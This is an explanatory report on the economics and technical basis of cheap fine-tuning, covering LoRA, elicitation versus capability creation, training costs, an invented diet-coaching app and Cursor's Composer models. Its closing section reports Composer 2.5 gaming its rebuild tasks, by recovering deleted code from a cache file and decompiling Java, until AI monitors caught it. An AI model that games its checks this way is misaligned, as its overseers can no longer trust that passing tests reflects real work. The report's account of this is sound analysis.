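# Cheap fine-tuning and the AI market: concentration, safety responsibility and liability

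## The firms and training steps behind a customised model

A general-purpose AI model is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then handle many kinds of task, such as answering questions, writing code or summarising documents. Few firms can afford to build a leading one from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of US dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. Changing an existing model's behaviour takes much less work. A firm that had no part in building the model can train it a little further on a few thousand examples so that it answers in a different tone, keeps to a different format or refuses different requests.

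Many people now customise existing models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of which seem to be altered versions of earlier ones. One firm supplies nearly all of the resulting product's capabilities, and another firm, often far smaller, decides how it behaves.

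### What training does to a model

A model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit in a large network affects the units after it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026, has 3 trillion parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps so that the model's output comes closer to what the trainer wants.

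Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and the model learns to predict them. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The parameters start as random values, so pretraining sets all of them. The resulting model has broad knowledge, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because questions often appear together in the text it was trained on.

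Post-training is all training after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and the trainer rewards the better ones, based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct.

Inkling, a model that the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, went through all of these stages. According to Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes*, the company pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens (small chunks of text, image, audio or video), then used supervised fine-tuning on material generated by other companies' open models, then reinforcement learning on more than 30 million attempts. Reinforcement learning used most of the post-training compute. A developer can also do more post-training on a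 model it has already released. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July.

Some engineers use "base model" only for the raw output of pretraining. Firms that build on other firms' models tend to use it for whatever model they started from, even if its developer had already post-trained it. This wider sense is more useful for identifying what each firm supplied.

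Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples or tasks, and it varies widely in scale. Behavioural customisation is a light form that changes how a model responds but adds little new ability, and a few thousand examples can have a large effect. Fine-tuning also includes much larger and more expensive projects such as Composer 2, a programming model from Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), Cursor started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on a large body of data made up mainly of code, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model...* (2026) reports a Cursor employee's statement that only about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model.

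In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how many of a model's parameters later training changes by comparing published models before and after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning left 6–15% of the parameters unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5–96% unchanged. When they reran two of the reinforcement-learning jobs and updated only the parameters that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model. Their best explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly works on text the model was already likely to produce, so it has less to correct.

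Other measurements don't fit this neatly. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), about 98% of parameters changed in every post-trained version of one 14-billion-parameter model, including the version trained with reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a parameter as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the typical spread of values in its group, and by that standard no parameter changed in either of two reinforcement-learning runs. The share of "changed" parameters therefore depends heavily on the cutoff, and the often-quoted 5–30% figure for reinforcement learning deserves little weight by itself. The size of the movement is more informative. In the *What Broke & Why* run that could alter all the parameters, the main groups shifted by roughly 0.1%. A model trained this way is numerically almost identical to the original and is likely to keep most of its abilities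 and flaws.

Often the trainer leaves the original parameters alone altogether. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes them and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The parameters sit in large tables of numbers (matrices), and for each table W the adapter adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites an adapter with 37.7 million parameters for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion. That is about one new parameter for every 4,600 original ones.

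Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that adapters did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind only when there was more data than the adapter could absorb. A server can also keep one copy of the base model in memory along with many adapters, so a cloud company can run customised models for many customers on the same machines.

### The chain of firms and the two routes

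Four parties matter most. The base developer trains and releases the base model. The cloud host rents out the computers on which others train and run models, and sometimes distributes the models as well. The fine-tuner trains the base model further and offers the result as a product, and the user applies it to a task. Williams and colleagues divide the parties more finely, listing seven kinds of actor, including data suppliers and app stores. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds the recipient, a person who is affected by an AI system but had no part in producing those effects.

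Moonshot developed Kimi, the base model for Composer 2. A company called Fireworks ran the model and held the commercial licence, Cursor fine-tuned it, and programmers used it. Cursor did not at first tell those programmers about Kimi. According to The Decoder, the connection came out only after Moonshot's staff had examined the model. Users may therefore not know whose model a product is built on. A fine-tuner can also stop using a base developer's models. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Cursor, by then part of SpaceX, told two committees of the US Congress that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

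A fine-tuner can get access to a base model in two ways. The first is to download it. Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, and anyone can then copy such an open-weight model, run it on their own or rented machines and change it. The developer doesn't see the fine-tuner's training examples and may never learn that the customised version exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall open weights after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them where no one is monitoring.

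The other way is hosted fine-tuning, where the parameters stay on the servers of the base developer or a cloud company. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The fine-tuner cleans its data, uploads it and pays a fee that depends on the amount of training data. It then pays for each use of the finished model, because the model runs on the provider's machines. The paper's examples are Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both built legal assistants by fine-tuning OpenAI models on their own legal data.

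Fine-tuning a model takes little expertise. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a customer picks a Gemini model, uploads a file of examples and presses a button. The customer can also set the adapter size and the number of passes through the data, or leave the defaults. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The customer gets an address to which its app can send questions, but not the model itself.

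The two routes overlap in practice. Thinking Machines runs a paid fine-tuning service called Tinker, which also trains other companies' open-weight models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker had added Moonshot's Kimi K2. Thinking Machines offers both routes for its own model, Inkling. The full weights are on Hugging Face, and customers can fine-tune the model on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company concedes that Inkling is not the strongest model available and promotes it as a good base for customisation. This suggests that at least one developer releases a model mainly so that other firms can fine-tune it.

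Williams and colleagues argue that a fine-tuner with the weights can test and repair the model more thoroughly than one that reaches it only through a provider's interface. But the base developer loses most of its oversight when the fine-tuner holds the weights. With hosted fine-tuning, the provider has the training examples on its own servers, runs the finished model, and can stop running it.

### A diet coach

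There are surprisingly few verified cases of a fine-tuner's changes causing a concrete injury. Williams and colleagues suspect this is partly because it is hard to prove that the changes caused the harm. An invented case avoids that difficulty because its facts can be set in advance.

A firm of twelve people sells a dieting app and wants to add a coach to it. It downloads an open-weight model whose developer has post-trained it to be helpful and, among other things, careful with medical questions. The staff collect 5,000 conversations between human coaches and their clients and choose the ones in which the coach is warm and encouraging. None of the conversations recommends anything dangerous. The firm rents a machine from a cloud host, trains an adapter on the conversations, checks that the new coach sounds friendly, and launches it. The staff don't intend to weaken any safeguard, but they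 also don't test the coach on questions about fasting.

Some months later, a user tells the coach that they plan to fast for a long time and asks for advice. The coach praises the plan and offers tips for sticking to it. The user follows the tips and is badly hurt.

The base developer knew, or could have found out, how its model handles questions about fasting. It could also have known in general terms that further training sometimes makes a model less cautious, but it could not have known that this firm was building a diet coach. The cloud host knew that a customer had rented a machine. It might have been able to look at the files on the machine, but 5,000 friendly chats about food would have given it little reason for alarm.

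The firm knew far more about the setting. It had picked the conversations, knew its customers wanted to lose weight, and could easily have guessed that some would ask about fasting. Because it had the weights, it could have put the same fifty fasting questions to the model before and after training and compared the answers. It could not easily have known how the developer had made the original model cautious, or how firmly that caution would hold. The user knew at least some of their own state of health and chose to fast. They did not know which model the app was running on, or that someone had trained it to encourage people.

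Reed and colleagues give three reasons why risks go unnoticed in chains like this one. Firms keep what they know to themselves, often for commercial reasons. A firm may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several firms' work is combined, and appear only when the product is in use. All three may apply to the diet coach, but the last fits best. The base model's answers were reasonably careful and the conversations were harmless, but training the model on those conversations caused the problem. This doesn't excuse anybody, because someone could have tested the combination before it reached the public.

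If the firm had used hosted fine-tuning, the provider would have held the conversations, run the coach every time a user wrote to it, and been able to shut it down after the first complaint. The provider would have had a better chance of noticing the problem, though it might not have looked.

The case raises three questions. If twelve people can make a product like this for very little money, will the market fill with independent suppliers, or with small brands that all depend on a few base developers? Who must make the coach safe, when the developer understands the model and the firm understands the customers? Who compensates the injured user if the firm that trained the coach can't pay?

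## What a few thousand examples change, and what they do not

The diet-coaching firm used 5,000 conversations to make its coach sound warm, which was plenty. If it had also wanted the coach to calculate insulin doses for clients with diabetes, another 5,000 examples might have produced a coach that discussed insulin fluently but still got many of the doses wrong. How much a small firm can do with cheap fine-tuning therefore depends on whether its customers mostly want a different tone or a skill the model lacks.

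### Behaviour and capability

Behaviour is how a model responds, including its tone, its format, the requests it turns down and the aims it pursues. Capability is what it can do, such as solving an equation or noticing that two clauses of a contract conflict. A model can have a capability and rarely use it. For example, a freshly pretrained model that could solve a maths problem may respond by writing more problems instead.

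Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make the distinction more exact. They start from the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce on a limited budget for sampling, search and training. They call post-training capability elicitation when it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and capability creation when it enlarges the set. They limit the set to what is practical because a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, so almost nothing is strictly impossible for it.

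When reinforcement learning holds a model close to its starting point, its ideal result has the form

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z

Here p₀ is the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, and q is the probability after training. R is the reward, β sets how tightly training holds the model to the original, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probabilities the model already had. If it multiplies the odds of a good answer by 1,000, a model that used to give one once in 100 tries will now do so about 91% of the time, but a model that used to give one once in a billion tries will do so only about once in a million, too rarely for users to notice.

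Supervised fine-tuning can bring in more information from outside the model, because the examples may come from experts or a stronger model. Li and Liu therefore reject the common view that supervised fine-tuning only elicits behaviour the model already has, while reinforcement learning creates new behaviour. They class many cases of instruction following, format control and style as easy, because the model can already produce the behaviour reliably and training just stabilises it.

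A firm can't always tell beforehand whether it will be eliciting or teaching. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out, a hidden capability and a missing one can produce the same score before training. Their measure looks at the course of the training instead:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L

Each ℓ is the model's surprise at the right answer, in bits, just before it trains on that example. L is its average surprise on new examples after training, and n is the number of training examples. Suppose a model starts at 10 bits per answer and ends at 2. The excess is about 80 bits if it reaches 2 after ten examples, and about 4,000 if it improves steadily over 1,000. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can often elicit much of a model's best performance, provided the model already had the capability.

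A small trial run can be informative, but it can also mislead. Donoway and colleagues show that a model improves early on just from learning the format of the answers. A firm that sees a big jump after its first hundred examples may have taught the model only what an answer should look like.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known statement of the idea that a small amount of data can redirect a large model. It proposes that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, meaning training a model to respond as users want, then teaches it which formats to use. If this "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

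"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a 65-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Of these examples, 750 came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote or selected the other 250 by hand. They used no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also beat a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

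Variety and quality mattered more than quantity. In tests on a smaller model, varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than the more uniform wikiHow articles. Filtering out poor answers also helped, but simply adding more examples did little. Adding 30 handwritten dialogues made LIMA much better at long conversations.

This is good evidence that a thousand examples can turn a raw model into an assistant that people like. It is weaker evidence about capability. The prompts were mostly open-ended and the workers chose the answer they preferred, so a well-presented answer could win without being correct.

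Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets of examples, up to 10,000 or more, in maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

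P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples. The law can't hold forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the models kept improving throughout the tested range.

They also separated mistakes in format from mistakes in reasoning. After about 100 examples, a model had mostly learned the required format. Further examples improved the format little, but they continued to reduce mistakes in reasoning.

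In their most useful comparison, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. On GSM8K, a test of school maths word problems, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers using the same method as LIMA's evaluation, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24%. GPT-4o did better on the multi-step questions, where it usually preferred the copy trained for the task. Still, a firm that relies on people's or models' preferences could badly misjudge a product whose answers have to be right.

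In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert also calls the hypothesis wrong. A few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat tests, but the gains don't always carry over to harder work. Lambert still thinks most post-training draws out and strengthens behaviour already in the base model, and compares it to a Formula 1 team that makes its car much faster over a season while keeping the same chassis and engine. On this view, the hypothesis is roughly right that the ability comes from the base model, but wrong to treat drawing it out as minor work.

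### Measuring the change in bits

Much of this dispute came from vague terms. How few examples count as few, and what score counts as having a capability? Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these terms with the length of a computer program. A task T consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring the answers. Its complexity at score d is

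C(T at score d) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least d on T

For 90% on school maths, that program would have to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional version lets the program use a model:

C(T at score d, given the model) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least d on T when it can call on the model's weights

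The model's weights don't count towards the program's length, so the program has to contain only what the model lacks, which might be a prompt, some training examples or an adapter. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks have high complexity without the model and low complexity with it.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Their figures are therefore upper limits on the shortest length. They counted the Python script and any data or adapter it loads, but not standard software libraries. They also used the model to compress the training examples, so text the model already predicts well adds little to the length. They had no good way to estimate complexity without a model, so this half of the claim is plausible but unmeasured.

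Researchers tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 32-billion versions of Olmo3 on school maths, English-to-French translation and following precise instructions such as "do not use commas". On their own, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the maths. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph of text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, raised it to 78.4%. In translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion model's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

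These figures also fit the critics' results. The 151-kilobyte program is about 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%, but it scores only six points higher. Much longer programs brought no substantial gain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the target score in their definition because the early improvement takes very little information compared with the large amount needed for the last part.

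A short program can still take a lot of work to find, because its length measures only the finished program. Some of the maths programs contained small adapters trained on a dataset of 395,000 examples. The 151-kilobyte figure therefore indicates how little a model may lack, but is a much weaker guide to the work needed to supply it.

### The spending behind a small change

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared the same models at different stages of training. Pretraining raised the best score they could get from Olmo3 7B on the maths from 1.1%, with random parameters, to 67.6%. But getting the best out of a model that had only been through pretraining could take a very long program. Olmo3 7B needed about 0.6 megabytes on maths and 3 megabytes on instructions. SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes on maths, roughly the size of the whole model, so the best "small change" to it was in effect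 a complete new set of weights.

Post-training removed most of this difficulty. After it, increasing the program's length beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made almost no difference to the score. Scores also rose, with SmolLM3's best maths result going from 58.4% to 82.8%. The developers' post-training included training data for both the maths test and the instruction test, so part of the effect may come from direct practice. The model may be less prepared for a customer's task that post-training didn't cover.

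That post-training was far bigger than anything a twelve-person firm would do. Olmo3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, some 60,000 times as much text as LIMA's dataset. A model that is cheap to adapt is therefore often one that somebody has already spent heavily on, in both pretraining and post-training. The diet-coaching firm started from such a model. If the developer had released only the pretrained version, the firm would have had to teach it to hold a conversation and to be careful with medical questions before working on its warmth.

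The same caution applies to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), in which training just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. The model's developer had already post-trained it, and the new training used reinforcement learning on 7,500 problems with checkable answers. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The paper also lists a GSM8K score of 88.2%, taken from earlier work, for the model before this training, so much of the gain may reflect how the model was prompted and scored.

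Developers keep spending on post-training because it keeps improving results on hard tasks. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model. The model's score on DeepSWE, a coding test, rose steadily with spending, from 58.4 to 72.6. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), reasoning scores were still improving at 500,000 examples. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of computing to use for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. These models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue, but it suggests more spending on post-training as budgets grow.

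More data helps only if it contains something new. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on records of an AI agent working through computer tasks. Increasing the number of records from 31,600 to 100,000 raised the model's success rate at fixing real software faults by 7.7 percentage points, to 55.7%. Performance levelled off when they instead reached 100,000 by recording more attempts at the same tasks. The better dataset included rewritten versions of some tasks, which turned 997 problems into more than 21,000 differently worded ones. A small firm with a few hundred real cases could do the same, though it would still need a capable model to rewrite the tasks and solve them.

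### Tone, refusals and contracts

Changing a model's tone is about as cheap as the premise suggests. A post-trained model can already write warmly, curtly or in character, so the trainer only has to make one style the default. A few hundred good conversations would probably be enough, and a written instruction at the start of each chat might work without any fine-tuning. Checking the result is the difficult part, because a coaching model can sound friendly even when its advice about fasting is unsafe.

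LIMA's 1,000 training examples included 13 in which the assistant fully or partly declined a harmful request and explained why. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts and found that it answered 80% safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when that intent was implicit. Although 30 prompts make a rough test, the pattern is plausible, because a model can learn to refuse from very few examples but has to understand requests to recognise every one it should refuse.

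Suppose the diet-coaching firm wants the coach to stop advising on long fasts and send people to a doctor. A few dozen examples could well be enough for users who write "I'm going to fast for two weeks". But the examples could teach the model this rule without giving it the medical judgment to apply it everywhere. A user who mentions having had only water since Sunday is harder to catch, and the firm depends mostly on how well the base model already understands such hints. Training can also weaken refusals that nobody meant to change, so the firm would need to test the coach on other topics too.

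A hundred examples might teach a model to draft contracts that look professional, with numbered clauses, defined terms and a signature block. A reliable draft also needs a termination clause that agrees with the payment clause forty paragraphs earlier, and a liability cap that is valid under the law the parties chose. No experiment here measured contract drafting. The closest evidence comes from multi-step reasoning and software repair, where models kept making fewer substantive errors long after they had learned the format. Cursor and Harvey, which sell products for difficult work and not just a style of writing, have accordingly trained them much more extensively.

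The law also changes after a model's training data ends, and fine-tuning is not always the best way to keep up. Raghavendra and colleagues took a model already trained to reason in steps and either fine-tuned it on 100 recent news events or put the relevant event in the prompt. On questions that required a further step of reasoning, the model answered 55% correctly after fine-tuning and 71% correctly with the event in the prompt. The prompt always contained the right fact, which a real search system won't always find. Even so, a legal-software firm may do better by looking up a new statute and putting it in the prompt than by fine-tuning the model on it.

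The difficulty of each of these requests depends on what the base model can already do. In Raghavendra and colleagues' tests, the better base models stayed ahead at every number of examples tested. A firm that trains a weaker model to draft contracts may therefore spend a great deal to get it to where a better one starts. If next year's base model drafts sound contracts without further training, the firm and its competitors will need examples only for their house styles.

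## What customisation costs

At late-2026 prices, the training run that makes the diet coach sound warm would cost about $7 to $500, depending mainly on the base model. The firm's other costs are much larger. Some companies have spent millions of dollars customising a model.

### The training run

Suppose the firm's 5,000 conversations average 1,000 tokens each and the model reads them all three times. The run then processes 15 million tokens. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations:

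C ≈ 6 × N × D

D is the number of tokens and N is the number of parameters the model uses on each one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

N can be much smaller than the whole model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Moonshot's K2 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token, according to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). The model card in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* lists the same two figures for a more recent version. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the comparison is:

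Diet coach: 6 × 32 billion × 15 million ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

Pretraining: 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

The coach needs about one millionth of the computing used for pretraining. The fraction is even smaller for later versions. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*, Moonshot trained that model on about 15 trillion further tokens, which lowers the fraction to about one in two million. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation for the newer Kimi K3 because NVIDIA lists the size of its training data as undisclosed.

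The table gives the price of 15 million training tokens from two hosts. The prices for Fireworks AI, which ran Kimi for Cursor, are from early November 2026. Those for Tinker are from July 2026 and come from *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026).

| Base model | Method | Price per million tokens | Price of the run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 billion parameters | Adapter | $0.50 | $7.50 | Fireworks AI |
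| Kimi K2.6 | Adapter | $4.84 | $73 | Huynh |
| Over 300 billion parameters | Adapter | $10 | $150 | Fireworks AI |
| Over 300 billion parameters | All parameters | $20 | $300 | Fireworks AI |
| Kimi K3 | Customer's own training code | $32.55 | $488 | Fireworks AI |

Tinker charges only slightly more for Kimi K2.6 than the $4.10 it charges for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, although Kimi is about 37 times as large. Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* explains that the cost depends on how many parameters a model uses on each token rather than its total size.

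These prices are well above the cost of the chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert operations into dollars by assuming that a chip achieves 15–35% of its top speed in pretraining and fine-tuning, and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At the midpoints of both ranges, the coach's run takes a little over three chip-hours and costs about $7. A host that charges $150 also has to pay for idle machines and for the work of spreading a huge model over many chips. Huynh finds a smaller gap for an 8-billion-parameter model, which costs about 9 cents per million tokens on a rented chip and 40 cents on Tinker. Huynh's article appeared on the blog of Beam, which rents out chips, but it is plausible that renting a chip is cheaper.

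### The base model behind it

By the same method, pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens would cost about $7.5 million, with a plausible range of $4 million to $17 million. This covers a single successful run and excludes staff, data and the experiments the developer used to decide what to run.

Denain and Wu, who work with the research group Epoch AI, estimated the size of that omission. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the spending from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from what is known about each model. Final runs made up 22.6% of spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to smaller trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models the companies never released.

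If Moonshot's spending followed a similar pattern, a $7.5 million run would correspond to roughly $33 million to $78 million of research computing. This estimate is loose because the shares cover everything a company did over about a year, including work towards later models, and Moonshot is not among the three companies. MiniMax's figures also depend heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Still, all three companies spent several times as much on other research computing as on final runs, so the price of the final run is a poor measure of what a base model costs to develop.

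Development also costs more for the first company to build a model of a certain quality, because it has to pay for many ideas that fail. A later company can learn from publications, train on the first company's outputs, or benefit from knowing that the goal is achievable. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. The diet-coaching firm is in a better position than any follower because it downloads the finished model and repeats none of the research.

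### Examples, tests and servers

The firm already had an archive of conversations, but someone had to read them. Reading 5,000 conversations at three minutes each takes 250 hours, or $10,000 of staff time at $40 an hour. That is more than sixty times the price of a $150 run. Without an archive, writing the conversations by hand at twenty minutes each would cost about $67,000. A model could write them for much less, since five million tokens of output from Kimi K3 cost $75 at Fireworks' standard price, but the firm would still have to check them.

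Testing is expensive for the same reason. The before-and-after comparison on fifty fasting questions produces 100 answers, which a dietitian could read in about a day. A test that also covers medication, pregnancy, eating disorders and other topics might need 1,000 questions, and so 2,000 answers. At five minutes an answer, reading them would take about 167 hours and cost some $13,000 at $80 an hour. The firm could have another model mark the answers, but a model that gives friendly answers higher marks may well miss the dangerous ones. Testing is also easy to skip, as the firm largely did, because the coach works without it.

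After launch, servers may be the largest cost. Fireworks lets customers run a fine-tuned model on shared servers or on chips reserved for them. It bills reserved chips by the second, in addition to the charge for training. A small model fits on one H100 chip, which costs $8 an hour, or about $5,800 for a month of continuous use. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs at least four of the larger B300 chips, and four cost $60 an hour, or about $43,000 a month. By default, the service switches off a deployment after an hour without use, so a customer whose app is idle at night would pay less.

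Sharing machines with other customers makes a large difference to the cost. Suppose the coach answers 10,000 messages a month, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. At Fireworks' shared price for the ordinary Kimi K3, this would cost $105 a month. The firm could get that price by using the unmodified model with a written instruction. Training its own version makes financial sense only if the instruction doesn't work well enough, or if the host can keep many customers' adapters on the same machines.

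The firm may also have to repeat the work if its base model is withdrawn, because its adapter won't work on a different model. Tinker opened in October 2025 and had retired its whole original line-up of models by June 2026, according to Huynh. The host Doubleword shut down its copy of Inkling on 30 October, within four months of the model's release, according to its *Inkling* page. Doubleword recommends replacing it with Nemotron 3 Ultra, which comes from a different developer. A base developer can also close its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI has decided to do.

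The firm can keep an old open-weight model running on machines it rents, but it misses the improvements in newer ones. If it switches to a newer model, it can reuse its 5,000 conversations and pay another $150 for training. It would have to repeat its tests, because the new model may handle fasting quite differently.

### Composer 2

Cursor's programming model shows how far the cost can rise. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as its base model after comparing candidates on its own code, among other tests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor then continued the pretraining in three phases. The first used most of the computing, on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. A shorter second phase extended this to 256,000 tokens so that the model could work with long histories, and the third was a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.

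During reinforcement learning, the model worked on programming problems inside copies of Cursor's product, using the same tools that customers' models use. Cursor updated all the model's parameters and never trained on the same problem twice. The training ran on chips in three regions, and its platform could manage hundreds of thousands of simulated computers in each cluster.

The continued pretraining was expensive, but Cursor had evidence that it helped. The company trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards afterwards.

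Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2 went into its Kimi base model and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder reported the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is less plausible because much of Cursor's work was reinforcement learning. The proportion may have legal consequences for Cursor.

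Moonshot's two rounds of pretraining for K2.5 used about 30.5 trillion tokens, or 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If that was a quarter of the total, Cursor's three quarters came to about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, as much as six million diet-coach runs. At Denain and Wu's prices, this would cost tens of millions of dollars. The true figure could be well outside that range, because Cursor used newer chips and Robinson may have measured the share in some other way. The quarter probably also understates how much Cursor relied on Moonshot's work, because it seems to leave out the experiments Moonshot ran to develop its model.

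Cursor published these scores, in percent:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, developer's own figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

The largest gain by far is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' programming sessions. GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 on it and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2, so Composer 2 was competitive with the leading models of early 2026 on this kind of work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, where the model has to fix reported faults in public software, Composer 2 scored less than a point above the figure that Kimi's developer reported for Kimi. Cursor argues that such tests are too narrow and that their answers leak into training data. That may be true, but a test built by the company selling the model could favour that model.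 The safest reading is that customisation greatly improved the model on tasks like those of Cursor's customers and improved it much less on others.

The training probably also created some new capability, in Li and Liu's sense. If reinforcement learning only made existing good answers more frequent, the model would succeed more often on the first attempt but would solve few extra problems when allowed several. Cursor found that the model improved throughout the training both on first attempts and when allowed several.

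### Composer 2.5

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the next version, which started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights and trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks. In one type of task, an AI agent deleted a feature from a working program, the model had to rebuild it, and the program's tests automatically checked the result.

As the model improved, it found ways around the exercise. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a library. Cursor caught these shortcuts with AI monitoring tools, an extra cost that a firm training a model on friendly conversations wouldn't have.

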